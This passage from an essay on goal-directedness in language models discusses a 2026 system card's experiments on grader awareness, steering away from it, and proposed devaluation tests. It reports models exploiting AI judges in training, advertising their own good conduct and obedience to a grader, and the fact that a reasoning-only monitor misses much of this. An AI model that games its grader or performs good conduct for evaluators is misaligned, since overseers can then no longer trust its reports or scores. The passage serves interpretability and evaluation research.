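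Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, gave more detail than the earlier Opus 4.8 card. The experiments used a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one. Anthropic divided its coding environments into two groups, according to whether the risk of a model exploiting an AI judge was high or low. Signs of grader awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk group, and exploitative awareness appeared almost exclusively there.

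A second method supported the translations. The researchers recorded the network's activity on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and on versions adding, for example, that an AI judge would grade the style. Each difference in activity gave a direction that should correspond to grader awareness. Activity in the high-risk environments lay further along these directions, especially in the episodes that the first method had flagged.

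The model's activity therefore differs between environments that are more and less open to exploitation. But Anthropic labelled the environments, and the difference may only reflect the kind of task, in which a judge scores the model's conduct as well as its code, rather than how easy the grader is to exploit.

In the high-risk environments, awareness grew over training. Most of the growth was in a passive belief that grading would happen, and signs of exploitation rose less. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

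### Suppressing the thought of a grader

Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affects behaviour. The researchers pushed the network's activity away from the grader-awareness directions at every layer, gently enough that the quality of the output barely changed. They compared the effect with that of a direction taken from two unrelated sentences about a train. This comparison matters because, in a related experiment on Opus 4.8, meaningless directions had also made the model behave somewhat worse.

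The intervention reduced three habits: labelling small decisions as judgement calls, advertising the model's own good conduct, and declaring that it was following the user's instructions. It also lowered the reward for behaviour in the same environments, most when the direction referred specifically to a style that exploits an AI judge. The researchers saw little effect on the code itself but did not measure it. They found no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

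This is the existing experiment closest to the silencing step that Schulz and Scheuber propose. They would cut the link from cue to response and leave the agent's knowledge of outcomes intact, whereas Anthropic weakened the model's representation of its grader. The three habits should have continued if features of the prompt had triggered them without involving that representation.

The result doesn't establish flexible pursuit, because a sense of being graded could trigger a routine. Combining the intervention with a change of belief would help distinguish the two. Suppose synthetic documents convince one copy that the judge penalises declarations of obedience. If the copy pursues the judge's approval, thinking about the judge now makes it withhold them, so suppressing that thought should produce more declarations. If a sense of being graded just triggers the declarations as a routine, suppressing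 that sense should still produce fewer.

A further experiment suggests that routines do play some part. Anthropic made the user's messages in some training prompts more realistic and added parts of the software that surrounds the model in ordinary use. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Something in the original prompts must therefore have been encouraging the habits apart from grader awareness.

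Awareness was also low in transcripts from Anthropic's everyday use of the model. This is consistent with models inferring when nobody is grading them, but equally consistent with awareness depending on a trigger that ordinary requests lack.

These tools could also improve the knowledge check in a devaluation experiment by indicating what a model believes when it acts. In one transcript, Mythos 5 ended a supposedly exhaustive search after a single tool call. The translated activity referred to running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. The model may have stopped because of this false belief, though an observer might have blamed a habit of stopping early. Anthropic warns that a translation may show only what the model associates with its situation, not why it acts.

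### General measures of goal-directedness

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues introduced *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, a general measure of how far an agent pursues goals. It measures how much better one can predict the agent's choices by assuming that it tends to maximise some quantity than by guessing at random. An agent that always presses the better of two levers scores one bit per choice, the highest possible score with two options. The agent gets this score whether it expects food or presses out of habit, because the calculation uses only its choices. The measure can distinguish a routine from reward pursuit only in situations where the two lead to different choices.

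*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities. It estimates from the model's performance on subtasks how well it should do on a whole task, then compares that estimate with its actual performance. If a model's abilities implied a score of 80 and it scored 60, it would be using about three-quarters of them. This comparison helps to distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of skill, which was also difficult in the transfer experiments. But a model following a routine that happens to solve the task would score well, and one that used all its skill to game the grader might score badly. The paper mentions devaluation as a test of goal-directedness in people but does not include it in its own measure.

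*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer. It puts an agent in a grid and changes the layout without making the task harder or easier. Such a change should hurt the performance of an agent that has memorised a route, but not of one that works out its route. The evaluation also includes tasks with several goals, and probes the network for information about the goal before and after the model reasons, much as researchers did with the Sokoban player.

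Changing the layout, however, tests only whether the agent can find a new route to the same goal. An agent that would keep heading for a square after it stopped earning reward could pass every version. The evaluation would become a devaluation test if it added a stage in which the agent learns, away from the grid, that one of two goal squares is now worthless. The probes could then show whether the agent still represented that square as its destination.
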